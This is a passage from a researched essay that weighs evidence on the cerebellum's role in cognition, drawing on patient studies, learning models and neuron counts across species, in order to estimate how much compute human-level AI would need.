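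A compute estimate doesn't depend on who is right about this. Both sides accept that people with almost no cerebellum have talked, remembered their lives and earned a living. The rest of the brain can therefore support those things, though these cases don't show that it can support everything a typical person does.

These brains may have rewired themselves as they grew, with other regions taking over work the cerebellum usually does, so they don't show that the cerebellum is idle in everyone else. But rewiring doesn't undermine a lower compute estimate, because a rewired brain still has only about 17 billion neurons.

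The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Babies who die early leave no test scores, which makes the published outcomes look better than they are. Adults with few symptoms may never have a scan, which makes the outcomes look worse than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### The syndrome after damage in adults

Neurologists long regarded the cerebellum as an organ of movement and mostly dismissed reports that damage to it affected thought. *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome* (Schmahmann and Sherman, 1998) challenged this view with a study of 20 patients whose disease appeared confined to the cerebellum. Thirteen had had strokes, and the others had inflammation after an infection, degeneration of the cerebellar cortex or, in one case, surgery for a tumour.

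In bedside tests, 18 of the 20 patients had trouble with executive functions, the abilities used to plan, switch between tasks and keep information in mind. Nineteen had difficulty drawing or copying diagrams. Fifteen had changes in behaviour or personality, such as flattened emotion or childish or impulsive behaviour. None had a standard aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke in the cortex, although six spoke ungrammatically. Large or two-sided damage had the greatest effect, especially in the posterior lobe, while damage limited to the anterior lobe had little effect.

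Thirteen patients took a full IQ test and averaged 15 points, or one standard deviation, below the norm. Vocabulary was almost normal, at 0.13 standard deviations below the mean. Patients averaged 2.7 standard deviations below on listing words that start with a given letter, and 5.9 standard deviations below on copying a complex figure. The true loss may have been greater, because the patients averaged nearly 14 years of education and had probably been above the norm before they fell ill.

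Slurred speech and clumsy hands could lower some of these scores. Lemon and Edgley add that people with cerebellar damage must consciously correct their posture and movements, which takes attention away from a test. But clumsiness can't explain the whole deficit. Schmahmann and Sherman gave tests that relied heavily on movement only to patients with good enough motor control. On a maze test, the patients drew the lines without difficulty but chose blocked paths.

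Timing is a larger concern, because 15 of the 20 patients had their bedside examination within about a month of falling ill, when the effects of sudden damage are at their worst. In the three patients whose brains Schmahmann and Sherman scanned for blood flow or energy use, activity was also low in parts of the cortex. This is diaschisis, a drop in the function of healthy tissue after it loses input from a damaged region. Diaschisis makes the cerebellum's own role hard to isolate, and it can fade. Four patients took the tests again one to nine months after onset, and most of their scores had returned to the normal range, though executive function was still one standard deviation below the mean. One college student's IQ rose by 21 points between two weeks and two months after onset.

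### How large the deficits are and how long they last

*Cognition in cerebellar disorders* (Reumers, Bongaerts and colleagues, 2025) combined 129 studies covering 3,140 adult patients. The table gives the average gap between patients and healthy people for each ability, in standard deviations. The last column converts each gap into the percentage of healthy people who would score below the average patient, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If patients had no deficit, this would be 50%.

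| Ability | Gap | Healthy people below the average patient |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 0.83 | 20% |
| Language, all tests | 0.81 | 21% |
| Language, producing words | 0.91 | 18% |
| Language, comprehension | 0.27 | 39% |
| Social cognition | 0.81 | 21% |
| Executive function | 0.68 | 25% |
| Visual and spatial skills | 0.68 | 25% |
| Memory for events | 0.64 | 26% |
| Verbal intelligence | 0.56 | 29% |
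| Attention | 0.56 | 29% |
| Working memory | 0.48 | 32% |

These gaps are real but moderate, and many patients would outscore the average healthy person. The large gap in language comes mostly from timed word-production tests. Very few of the studies that also gave a standard dementia screening test reported an average score in the impaired range.

The averages probably overstate the effect of losing cerebellar tissue. About 70% of the patients had degenerative diseases, many of which also damage other parts of the brain, and these patients generally did worse than those with a single area of damage. Reumers and colleagues also found signs that studies showing language and executive deficits were more likely to be published. But the patients with a single area of damage still had much of their cerebellum, and what remained could have taken over some of the work, so the figures don't show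 what would happen to an adult who lost all of it.

*The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome* (Ahmadian, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2019) covers ten studies of 212 adults with damage confined to the cerebellum, most of them tested within a year of diagnosis. The patients did significantly worse than healthy people on five of twelve tests. Two of the five involved listing words, one naming colours and reading under time pressure, one arranging blocks, and one visual memory. Patients repeated lists of digits as well as healthy people did, so poor attention or motivation probably doesn't explain the result.

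Neither analysis tracked patients over time, but results from a short screening scale for the syndrome suggest that some of the deficit fades. Abderrakib, Ligot and Naeije (2022), in *Cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome after acute cerebellar stroke*, gave the scale to 25 people within a week of a first cerebellar stroke, and 21 (84%) met its strictest criterion of three or more failed items. *The CCAS-scale in hereditary ataxias* cites an earlier study in which 54% of people with long-standing cerebellar strokes met the same criterion. The two studies tested different people, so recovery may not explain the whole difference.

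The scale also gives many false positives. *Optimizing selectivity of the Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome Scale* tested 209 patients and 232 healthy people, and the original scoring flagged 67% of the healthy group. Correcting for age, education and sex lowered that share but missed more patients. The word-listing items best distinguished patients from healthy people. This fits the meta-analyses, which also found some of the clearest deficits when patients had to produce words quickly.

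### Normal scores and lost skill

Someone can score normally on a test and still have lost a great deal of ability. Schmahmann and Sherman describe a 50-year-old communications director at a mutual fund company who went to work on the day of a small cerebellar stroke. Eight days later she did well on most bedside tests, but she said she had trouble making financial decisions that used to come easily, could no longer keep several things going at once, and lost track of what was happening when she read classic novels.

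Fiez and Stoodley think this pattern is typical. They compare the cerebellum to a supporting actor that makes thought faster, smoother and better at handling the unexpected, and note that most neuropsychological tests were designed with damage to the cerebrum in mind. Lemon and Edgley similarly speculate that people without a cerebellum might be best compared with gifted musicians and athletes, since most people make little use of what a full cerebellum can do.

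The patient evidence supports leaving the cerebellum out of the compute estimate if the target is competent reasoning and conversation at any speed. It gives much less support if the target is an expert working at full pace, because the patients lose more speed and fluency than knowledge. A machine might make up for the lost speed by running faster, but that would use some of the compute saved.

### What brain scans show

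Brain scans of healthy people suggest a much larger role for the cerebellum in thought than studies of the patients do. In 2011 Randy Buckner and colleagues used scans of 1,000 people at rest to match each point in the cerebellum with the cortical network whose activity most closely tracked its own. Most of the cerebellum matched association cortex, the areas involved in functions such as reasoning, language and memory, rather than areas for movement or the senses. With a few exceptions, the larger a network was in the cortex, the more of the cerebellum it matched.

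Correlations in brain activity at rest can show which regions communicate, but not what they do. To find out what parts of the cerebellum do, Maedbh King and colleagues scanned 24 people in a 2019 study as they performed 26 tasks, from finger movements to mental arithmetic. Different parts responded to different kinds of task, and the borders between them did not follow the folds that anatomists use to divide the cerebellum. In 2025, Colton Casto, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues identified four cerebellar areas that respond to both written and spoken language. One responded much more to language than to the nonlinguistic tasks they tried.

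None of this shows that the tasks need the cerebellum. Functional MRI detects changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow local activity, and in Howarth and colleagues' model most of the cerebellum's signalling energy goes on handling incoming signals. An area could therefore appear active during a sentence largely because the cortex is sending it a copy of the cortex's own activity, whether or not the area's output affects the task. The patient data suggest that this output matters fairly little for understanding language, since comprehension is among the abilities that damage affects least. That comparison is loose, though, because Reumers and colleagues pooled patients with damage in many places, and only some would have lost the cerebellum's language areas.

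Fiez and Stoodley object that neuroscientists hold the cerebellum to a stricter standard than the cortex. For example, people whose damage is limited to the front of the cortex's language region tend to recover from the resulting aphasia, and children can keep much of their language after surgeons remove the left cerebral hemisphere. Researchers still regard those areas as central to language. This is a fair criticism of how neuroscientists assign functions. For a compute estimate, it means also leaving out the parts of the cortex that people can do without, rather than adding the cerebellum back in.

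### Damage before birth, in childhood and in adulthood

Lemon and Edgley note that people born without a cerebellum have much milder impairments than adults who suddenly lose cerebellar tissue, presumably because their brains can organise themselves differently from the start. This adaptation can take decades. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man whose movement, thinking and emotional development were severely delayed in childhood and adolescence but improved over the years.

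It may also help if the damage is stable. *Structural and connectivity parameters reveal spared connectivity in young patients* cites work in which young people with a fixed malformation of the cerebellum kept their balance about as well as healthy controls, while those with a slowly progressing disease swayed more. But the malformations affected only the vermis and the stalks connecting the cerebellum to the brainstem, while the disease affected the whole cerebellum, so the amount of damage could also explain the difference.

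Damage to the cerebellum early in life does harm that adult damage doesn't. Fiez and Stoodley report that children treated for a cerebellar tumour, or whose cerebellum was injured through premature birth, often have lasting problems with thinking as well as movement, and that more severe malformations generally lead to worse outcomes. The harm seems to spread to the cortex. In 2014 Catherine Limperopoulos and colleagues studied 38 children who had been born prematurely and had damage only in the cerebellum. At an average age of nearly three, the children with smaller volumes in certain cortical areas had worse scores for movement, language and thinking. The group had earlier found that damage to one side of the cerebellum was associated with reduced growth in the opposite side of the cerebrum, where its main connections lead.

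A natural explanation is that signals from the cerebellum help the cortex develop, so losing them early leaves the cortex less capable. The evidence is only correlational, and premature birth can harm the cortex in ways that a scan misses. If the explanation is right, adults with cerebellar damage do better than their scans would suggest partly because their cortex had already developed with the cerebellum's help. Their abilities would then be much better evidence about the compute needed to run a mature mind than about the compute needed to train one.

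## What the cerebellum computes, and whether a computer would need it

Some people manage without a cerebellum, but their cases don't show what it adds in everyone else or whether a computer would need an equivalent. Neuroscientists have a good theory of how its circuit learns but still disagree about what the circuit is for. The leading proposals are that it predicts the results of movements, that it speeds up thought, and that it helps the cortex learn. These proposals have different implications for how much compute human-level AI would need.

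### The Marr-Albus-Ito model

David Marr (1969), Masao Ito (1970) and James Albus (1971) each proposed that the cerebellum learns by adjusting the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. In its modern form, the model works like this:

1. Mossy fibres bring in signals about the current situation and spread them over a much larger number of granule cells.
2. Each Purkinje cell adds up the signals from its parallel fibres, giving more weight to some than to others.
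3. A climbing fibre, an axon from a cluster of brainstem cells called the inferior olive, tells the Purkinje cell about errors. It fires only about once a second, but each signal has a powerful effect.
4. When the climbing fibre fires, the parallel-fibre synapses that were active just before become weaker. When it stays silent, active synapses become stronger.

Purkinje cells inhibit the cerebellum's output neurons, so the output neurons fire more when Purkinje cells fire less. Suppose an animal repeatedly hears a tone shortly before a puff of air hits its eye. Each puff makes the Purkinje cell's climbing fibre fire, which weakens the synapses that the tone had activated. Eventually the tone alone makes the Purkinje cell fire less, and the eye closes before the puff arrives.

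The mathematics is simple. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activity of each parallel fibre, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of their synapses, the Purkinje cell's output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

After each attempt, every weight changes by

change in wᵢ = −2 × ε × error × xᵢ

Here the error is the cell's output minus the output it should have had, and ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The climbing fibre signals the error by firing above or below its usual rate. *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues, 2020) shows that this rule moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The rule is the same as the Widrow-Hoff rule, an early method for training artificial neural networks.

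For example, suppose a cell has three parallel fibres, and the first and third are active (x = 1, 0, 1). The correct output is 0.4, and ε is 0.1.

| Attempt | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The second weight never changes, because its fibre was silent and could not have contributed to the error.

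The large number of granule cells makes up for a limitation of weighted sums. Suppose the right output is 1 for a tone, 1 for a light and 0 for both together. No pair of weights can produce this, because weights that give 1 for each alone give 2 for both. A third cell that fires only when the tone and light coincide solves the problem if it contributes −2. Parallel fibres only excite, but inhibitory cells could supply the negative contribution. With enough granule cells responding to different combinations, a Purkinje cell can learn almost any smooth relationship between inputs and output.

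In 1982 Ito and colleagues found the weakening of synapses that the theory required, though Marr had predicted strengthening. Parts of the model are still in doubt. *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding* points out that if a climbing fibre's signal is all-or-none, it can show that a response was wrong but not whether the cell did too much or too little. Kawato and colleagues suggest that the signal may vary in strength, because it consists of one to six spikes, and that silence could serve as the opposite signal. But climbing fibres normally fire only once a second, so they have little room to fire less.

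Another puzzle is how the cerebellum learns so much from so little experience. Kawato and colleagues imagine 10,000 separate learning units with a billion synapses each. By a standard formula, each unit would need 10 billion examples to get its error rate down to 5%. At 100 examples a second for eight hours a day, collecting them would take about nine and a half years. (They give 347 days, but their figures work out to ten times that.) The brain may therefore use a more efficient method than the classic model, or most of these synapses may store very little, in which case a computer could do the same work with far fewer parameters.

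### Forward models

Marr and Albus treated the cerebellum as a device that controls movement by itself, while Ito placed it on a side path that improves what other regions do. Ito also proposed that the cerebellum learns an internal model, a network that imitates how the body and the outside world respond. In 1998 Daniel Wolpert, Chris Miall and Mitsuo Kawato argued that it contains many such models.

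A forward model takes a copy of a command to the muscles and predicts the result. If a hand moves at one metre per second and the brain learns the hand's position 100 milliseconds late, the hand has already moved another 10 centimetres, so a correction based on that feedback alone would be based on the wrong position. A forward model starts from the old position, adds the movement that recent commands should have caused, and estimates where the hand is now. The difference between the prediction and the feedback that later arrives is the error signal for learning.

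Kawato and colleagues put this delay at about 30 milliseconds for reflex eye movements that follow a moving scene, and at more than 100 milliseconds for reaching towards something in view. The parallel-fibre synapses seem to accommodate the delay because each active synapse keeps a chemical trace that peaks after roughly 100 milliseconds, so a late error signal can still change the synapses responsible. A simulation that learned this way would have to store a similar trace for each recently active synapse, which would add to the computing resources needed for learning.

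An inverse model does the opposite of a forward model, computing which command would produce a desired movement. The two are hard to tell apart in recordings because signals about position and speed could belong to either. Two careful studies of monkeys reached opposite conclusions. Kawato and colleagues think the speed of the movements may explain the difference, since only fast movements need a command prepared in advance.

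### The same operation for thought

The cerebellar cortex looks similar throughout, unlike the cerebral cortex, whose areas differ in structure. Its regions connect with cerebral areas for thought as well as movement. Many neuroscientists have therefore suggested that the cerebellum performs one operation everywhere, which Jeremy Schmahmann named the "universal cerebellar transform". In Ito's 2008 version, the cerebellum learns to model the brain's thought processes just as it learns to model an arm.

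The theory is attractive, but Diedrichsen, King and colleagues (2019) argue in *Universal Transform or Multiple Functionality?* that the same wiring may carry out quite different computations depending on what it connects to. A forward model might describe the cerebellum's role in movement well but its role in understanding language badly. They also ask what the error signal would be for a forward model of meaning, and how its predictions would differ from those the cortex already makes. Some experiments suggest that the cerebellum helps people anticipate words from context. But it is also active when someone thinks of a verb to go with "apple", and it isn't clear why that task would need precise timing.

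Seven years later the question is still open. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026) describes studies of rodents and monkeys in which climbing fibres responded to rewards and missed rewards as well as to motor errors. In some of them, the fibres signalled that an outcome was surprising but not whether it was better or worse than expected, which does not fit the error term in the learning rule above. Disrupting the cerebellum's output in mice has also impaired their ability to hold a planned movement in mind, but not the movement itself, which seems surprising if the cerebellum specialises in split-second timing.

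*A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* cites a simulated cerebellum that learned to control movements but failed at complex recognition tasks and at learning from rewards. The paper proposes a reward-based learning rule instead, so the failure may be due more to the standard rule than to the circuit. Still, the result makes it less likely that the cerebellum is mainly responsible for perception or reasoning.

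### Byrnes's workaround argument

If the cerebellum exists mainly to deal with delays in neural signaling, a machine with shorter delays might not need it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, calls the whole cerebellum "a massive workaround" for how slowly neurons pass on signals. He makes this point while arguing that 1e14 FLOP/s is more than enough for human-level AI.

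His theory is a simple version of the forward-model idea. The cerebellum monitors signals elsewhere in the brain and learns to send the same signals earlier. If a certain pattern of activity usually precedes the firing of a neuron in the cortex by 0.3 seconds, the cerebellum sends that neuron's signal immediately. An earlier post, *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, explains how this could work for blinking. A "blink now" output is paired with a signal meaning that the animal should have blinked, which could come from neurons that fire when something touches the eye. The genes only have to pair the two signals, and the animal learns from experience when to blink. Applied to the cortex, the theory offers an answer to Diedrichsen and colleagues' question about error signals, since the cortex's own later output would show whether the prediction was right.

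The theory fits the patients' loss of speed and fluency, but so does any theory in which the cerebellum supports the cortex's work. Byrnes still held his theory in early 2026, although he hasn't tested it in simulations. The two corrections he added to the 2023 post in June 2024 don't affect the argument about the cerebellum. One raised his estimate of how much information a brain stores from about 10 gigabytes to as much as 100 gigabytes. The other distinguished the information a brain has stored from the larger capacity it may need for learning.

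His compute estimate doesn't depend on that argument either. He starts from a whole-brain figure of 1e14 synapses and subtracts nothing for the cerebellum. He uses the cerebellum to illustrate that hardware with different strengths might run the same kind of intelligence without copying everything the brain does to get around its own limitations.

### Delays in nerves, chips and the outside world

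Computers move signals faster than brains do. An axon carrying spikes at 5 metres per second takes 20 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres, while an electrical signal in a wire covers that distance in less than a nanosecond. Passing data between chips takes longer, often microseconds, but is still thousands of times faster than the axon.

A computer's delay includes the time it spends calculating as well as the time signals spend traveling. Suppose the cortex handles a signal in ten stages of 30 milliseconds each, for a total of 300 milliseconds. If all ten stages work at once on successive signals, a computer with the same total FLOP/s could put all its capacity into one signal and finish it in 30 milliseconds. But if each stage sits idle until the one before has finished, a computer that only matches the brain's average FLOP/s would take the full 300 milliseconds. Byrnes's argument works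 best in the first case, because in the second the computer would need more FLOP/s to avoid the delays that the cerebellum compensates for.

Computers can also benefit from using a faster process to predict the output of a slower one. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts several words and a large one checks them all at once, which produces text faster than the large model could alone. Byrnes proposes a similar role for the cerebellum. The small model usually takes far less compute than the large one, so a machine that needed this kind of prediction would not necessarily need a component on the scale of the cerebellum.

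Delays outside the computer are harder to remove. According to Kawato and colleagues, feedback is late partly because signals take time to travel through nerves, and partly because muscles take time to stretch, limbs to move and sense organs to respond. A robot with very fast chips must still wait for its motors to move its arm, and a camera that takes 60 pictures a second supplies a new one only about every 17 milliseconds. Catching a ball therefore requires predicting where it will be, whatever the hardware. Engineers have long built forward models into control systems for this reason.

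Such a machine may not need anything as large as the cerebellum. Kawato and colleagues suggest why the cerebellum might be unusually large. Training can adjust the middle layer of an artificial network to suit the task. The equivalent layer in the cerebellum, the granule cells, cannot learn this way, so it needs a huge variety of cells to ensure that useful combinations are available. A computer could train its middle layer and use a smaller one. Small artificial networks have learned to control robot arms, though moving a whole body with hundreds of muscles is much harder.

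Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain compute, commented on Byrnes's post that the cerebellum would be even harder to simulate than the cortex. Graphics chips run fastest when multiplying large, full grids of numbers, and the cerebellum's connections would leave those grids mostly empty. He thought running a brain model in that form would take more like 1e17 FLOP/s than 1e14. If so, FLOP counts understate how much a cortex-only machine saves compared with directly simulating the whole brain. The objection is much weaker for a machine that replaces the cerebellum with an ordinary trained network, because engineers could design that network to suit the chips.

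The outside delays hardly matter for a system that works entirely through text. Writing an essay doesn't require predicting the next 100 milliseconds. Live conversation is a partial exception. Diedrichsen and McDougle note that people return a genuine smile after a median of 750 milliseconds, and suggest that the cerebellum may help time such responses.

### Helping the cortex learn

The cerebellum may also help train the cortex. When a person makes a mistake, the brain has to work out which of its connections to change, and the feedback it needs may arrive long after the activity that caused the mistake. In 2023 Ellen Boven, Rui Ponte Costa and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum predicts this feedback so that the cortex can start learning before it arrives, an idea they call "feedback decoupling".

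They tested the idea with two artificial networks. One represented the cortex, and the other, representing the cerebellum, learned to predict the error feedback the first would later receive. The pair learned tasks such as line drawing and image captioning faster than the cortical network did alone. The predictions helped most when the cortical network could trace its errors back over only a short time.

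A computer has other ways to solve this problem. The standard method for training networks that work through time stores the activity from each step, then calculates how each connection affected the final error. This uses more memory but needs no second network to estimate the result. If feedback decoupling is the cerebellum's main contribution to learning, an engineer could probably leave the cerebellum out of the compute for training as well as for running the system.

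Two things complicate this. First, some feedback is late because events outside the learner take time, as when a student waits weeks for an exam result, and a good guess about that feedback could help any learner. Second, a system that keeps learning while it works may be unable to store everything until the outcome is known. Byrnes himself considers continuous learning essential for the kind of AI he has in mind, so this part of the cerebellum's job would apply to his machine after training too.

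The evidence that the brain works this way is indirect. The lasting harm from early damage, described earlier, suggests that the cerebellum helps set up the cortex. Diedrichsen and McDougle consider this explanation incomplete, because damage to the cerebellum's movement areas causes severe clumsiness at any age. A trained cortex evidently can't take over all of the cerebellum's work.

### The cost of a human Purkinje cell

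Most of what neuroscientists know about Purkinje cells comes from rodents, and human ones are more elaborate. In 2023 Silas Busch and Christian Hansel reported that nearly all human Purkinje cells have more than one main dendrite. They also found that in mice, about a quarter of Purkinje cells with this shape receive more than one climbing fibre, and that separate dendrites of the same cell can respond to different sensations. Such a cell might learn two things at once, each with its own error signal.

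Stefano Masoli and colleagues compared human and mouse cells in 2024 using recordings and computer models. Human cells had about 7.5 times as many dendritic spines, and the models suggested they could process 51 distinct input patterns, compared with 8 for mouse cells.

This makes little difference to the compute for firing decisions, because there are so few Purkinje cells. If a program had to treat each one as 51 separate neurons, the 15 million Purkinje cells estimated by Kawato and colleagues would count as about 770 million neurons, less than 5% of the number in the cerebral cortex. Cortical neurons may need more detailed models too, which would make the Purkinje cells' share even smaller.

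The number of synapses matters more. The earlier estimate of 5e12 for the cerebellum relied on figures for rat Purkinje cells. Diedrichsen and McDougle give about a million synapses per human Purkinje cell, or 1.5e13 for 15 million cells, and Kawato and colleagues give a total of 1e13. These figures raise the cerebellum's share of the synapses in the cerebellum and cortex from 3% to between 6% and 9%. If granule cells fire once a second and cortical neurons 0.16 times a second, its share of the spikes arriving at synapses rises from 17% to between 29% and 38%.

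At 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse and 100 FLOP/s per neuron, the saving from leaving out the cerebellum therefore rises from 17% of the total with the rat figures to 29–38% with the human ones. That still cuts the total by less than a factor of two, and the saving shrinks again if most of these synapses are silent, as they seem to be in rats.

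## Neuron counts and ability across species

Besides patients with a missing or damaged cerebellum, other animals provide evidence about which regions matter, because their brains combine the same regions in very different proportions. If the size of one region tracked ability across species better than the size of the whole brain, that would be some reason to base a compute estimate on that region. Many researchers think the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex tracks ability better than whole-brain size does, and the African elephant is their best example.

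### The elephant

Ranking species by brain size alone would put elephants and whales above humans. A traditional correction is the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score 7 to 8, the highest of any species. But African elephants score only 1.3, about the same as a squirrel, and capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, which behave more flexibly. Herculano-Houzel proposed that ability depends instead on the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, regardless of body size.

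Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons in half the brain of one adult male elephant. They cut it into 381 pieces, used the same counting method that Azevedo and colleagues had used on human brains, and doubled the results. The whole brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, and 250.7 billion of them (97.5%) were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human one but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

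If ability depended on the combined count, elephants would be far more capable than people. The cortical count ranks people first and elephants slightly below chimpanzees, which seems reasonable, since elephants cooperate and recognise themselves in mirrors as great apes do. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that the number of cortical neurons is the simplest explanation for human abilities. But the elephant is also the reason for leaving out the cerebellum, so it isn't an independent test of the cortical count.

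The elephant also shows how misleading it can be to assume that every neuron needs the same amount of compute. At 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, firing decisions would take 2.6e15 FLOP/s for an elephant's whole brain and 8.6e14 for a human's. For the cortex alone, they would take 5.6e13 for the elephant and 1.6e14 for the human.

Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, while the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that any cerebellar neurons beyond the usual ratio handle sensation and movement, perhaps for the trunk. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* offers some support. African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, have a relatively larger cerebellum (by about 15%) than Asian elephants, which wrap the trunk around them. However, the comparison covers only two species, which differ in more than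 their trunks.

On this theory, about 227 billion of the elephant's cerebellar neurons are extra. Humans have no extra ones, because their ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons is typical. This is a reason to discount the elephant's cerebellum, but not much of a reason to discount the human one.

### The whale counts

A few months after the elephant study, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) reported in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* that long-finned pilot whales have more cortical neurons than people. Using stereology, the older method based on slices, they found an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex of ten whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands, almost twice the human figure from the same method. Echolocation didn't seem to explain the number, because the auditory cortex had only 2.3 billion neurons, the same as the visual cortex. The researchers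 concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't account for human cognition.

A recount of another whale has since cast doubt on such figures. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied the elephant study's method to half a minke whale's brain. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, where a 2007 study using stereology had estimated 12.8 billion. The new figure is close to what they would expect from hoofed mammals, the whales' nearest living relatives on land. In that group the relationship is roughly:

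cortical neurons = 2.5e7 × (brain mass in grams)^0.6

The ten pilot whales' brains averaged 3,608 grams. The formula gives about 3.5 billion neurons for that weight, less than a tenth of the published count. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, had previously cited whales as evidence against relying on neuron counts, but withdrew that argument because of the minke result.

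The table gives counts made with the newer method.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

The new count is probably closer to the truth, but nobody has fully explained why the old ones were so high. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high counts to undersampling, since the 2007 study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But counting about 200 cells gives a random error of only about 7%. Random error should also push some estimates up and others down, yet all ten pilot whales came out between 29 and 46 billion. Uneven density doesn't seem to explain the high counts either, because the densest block of grey matter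 in the new minke study had 4,510 neurons per milligram, while the old total implies an average of about 11,300. The two methods may classify different cells as neurons, in which case some of the error could be in the new count.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that some other high figures for whales and dolphins come from averaging the densities of the cortex's layers without allowing for their thickness. The data in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* confirm this. For one area of a bottlenose dolphin's cortex, the published mean of 14,782 is the simple average of six layers whose densities range from 4,690 to 35,224. The top layer is the least dense and is relatively thick in these animals, so the true average must be lower.

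The minke result comes from a single animal, and nobody has recounted a pilot whale's neurons. Until someone does, the pilot whale is weak evidence against the cortical count.

### Crows and parrots

Evidence from birds supports comparing species by neuron count rather than brain mass. Crows and parrots do well on cognitive tests with brains much smaller than a monkey's, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens perform much like great apes. Their neuron counts are a likely reason. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Large parrots and crows have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains.

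Most of those forebrain neurons are in the pallium, the birds' counterpart of the cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* used the same data to compare the pallium with the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for each cerebellar neuron and songbirds have 0.98, compared with 0.26 for mammals. Parrots are therefore nearly the opposite of elephants, and they show that an animal can be clever without the four-to-one ratio of cerebellar to pallial neurons typical of mammals.

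Still, the number of neurons in a bird's pallium is not enough to judge its ability. A raven has roughly 1.2 billion, about a fifth as many as a chimpanzee has in its cortex. If the two really perform alike on cognitive tests, either the tests don't measure much of what the chimpanzee can do or the count leaves out something important about how the neurons work. *Bird brains* suggests that dense packing lets birds' neurons communicate faster. A FLOP/s estimate based on neuron and synapse counts would not reflect that difference in speed.

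Caspar and colleagues argue that neuron counts are only one of many influences on ability, and that the evidence for their importance is weaker than it appears. They know of one study that used measured neuron counts and also adjusted for shared ancestry. The adjustment matters because related species inherit similar brains and behaviour, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The study found that bird species with more neurons in the pallium more often invented new ways of feeding, but the number of neurons relative to body size also mattered. The evidence within species is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains did better on tests, but mice with more neurons did not.

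### Cortex and cerebellum growing together

The cortex's contribution to ability is hard to separate from the cerebellum's because their neuron counts usually rise together. Across the mammals whose neurons Herculano-Houzel's group has counted, a straight line with about 4.15 cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron accounts for 98% of the variation in cerebellar counts. A measure of ability that tracks one count will therefore nearly always track the other. Only a few species depart from this pattern, including the elephant, the minke whale (17 cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron) and the brown bear (37), so the argument depends heavily on each of them.

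Barton and Venditti (2014), in *Rapid evolution of the cerebellum in humans and other great apes*, used brain volumes from living monkeys and apes and a family tree of the species to estimate how fast the cerebellum and cortex grew along each branch. Growth in the two regions was closely linked, but on ape branches the cerebellum grew up to six times as fast relative to the cortex as on other branches. The human cerebellum is 31% larger than the pattern in monkeys predicts, and they estimate that this adds about 16 billion neurons, as many as in the whole human cortex. They suggest that these neurons helped apes, and later people, learn complicated sequences of actions such as making tools.

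Later studies disagree about how far apes depart from the pattern. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that the cerebellum grew relative to the rest of the brain on the branch leading to apes. But *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* found no statistical evidence that apes have relatively large cerebellums. It attributes such conflicts to small samples and small differences. Unlike Barton and Venditti's study, it did not estimate growth rates along each branch.

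If the expansion was real, natural selection probably favoured what those neurons did, but the benefit need not have been large, because 16 billion cerebellar neurons would use about 3% of the human brain's glucose at the energy use per neuron that Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2011. Still, the cerebellum's role in primate ability is hard to dismiss. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites a study in which the size of the cerebellum relative to the body predicted changes in general intelligence during primate evolution better than the other brain measures tested.

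### Bodies and senses

Larger animals generally have larger brains, so much of the brain may exist to control the body and process its senses. A machine without a body might then need much less compute than a whole-brain neuron count implies. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals, and about 90% among primates. They would find this puzzling if bodies placed no demands on the forebrain. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* describes a newer analysis of 201 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, in which neuron counts rose most steeply with body size in primates.

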